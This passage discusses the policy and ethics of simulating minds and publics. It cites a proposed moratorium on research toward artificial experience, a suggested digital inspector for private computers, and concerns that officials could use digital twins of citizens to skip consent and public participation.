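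Governments could also restrict what people may simulate. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research that could lead to artificial experience. That would rule out the most detailed world models. Bostrom and Shulman expect that regulators may eventually have to monitor what happens inside private computers. They suggest a digital inspector that could examine everything, report any crime and then erase its memory of the rest.

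Existing research ethics rules may not cover a government's search, even when it affects real people. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out that an official who uses a simulated public to predict opposition to a policy may not be doing "research" as officially defined, and so may not have to ask anyone's consent. It calls for reviews in proportion to the risk, and for simulated publics to supplement real participation, not replace it. A citizen who would have objected to a tax at a public meeting loses that chance if officials consult her digital twin instead, whether or not the twin feels anything.
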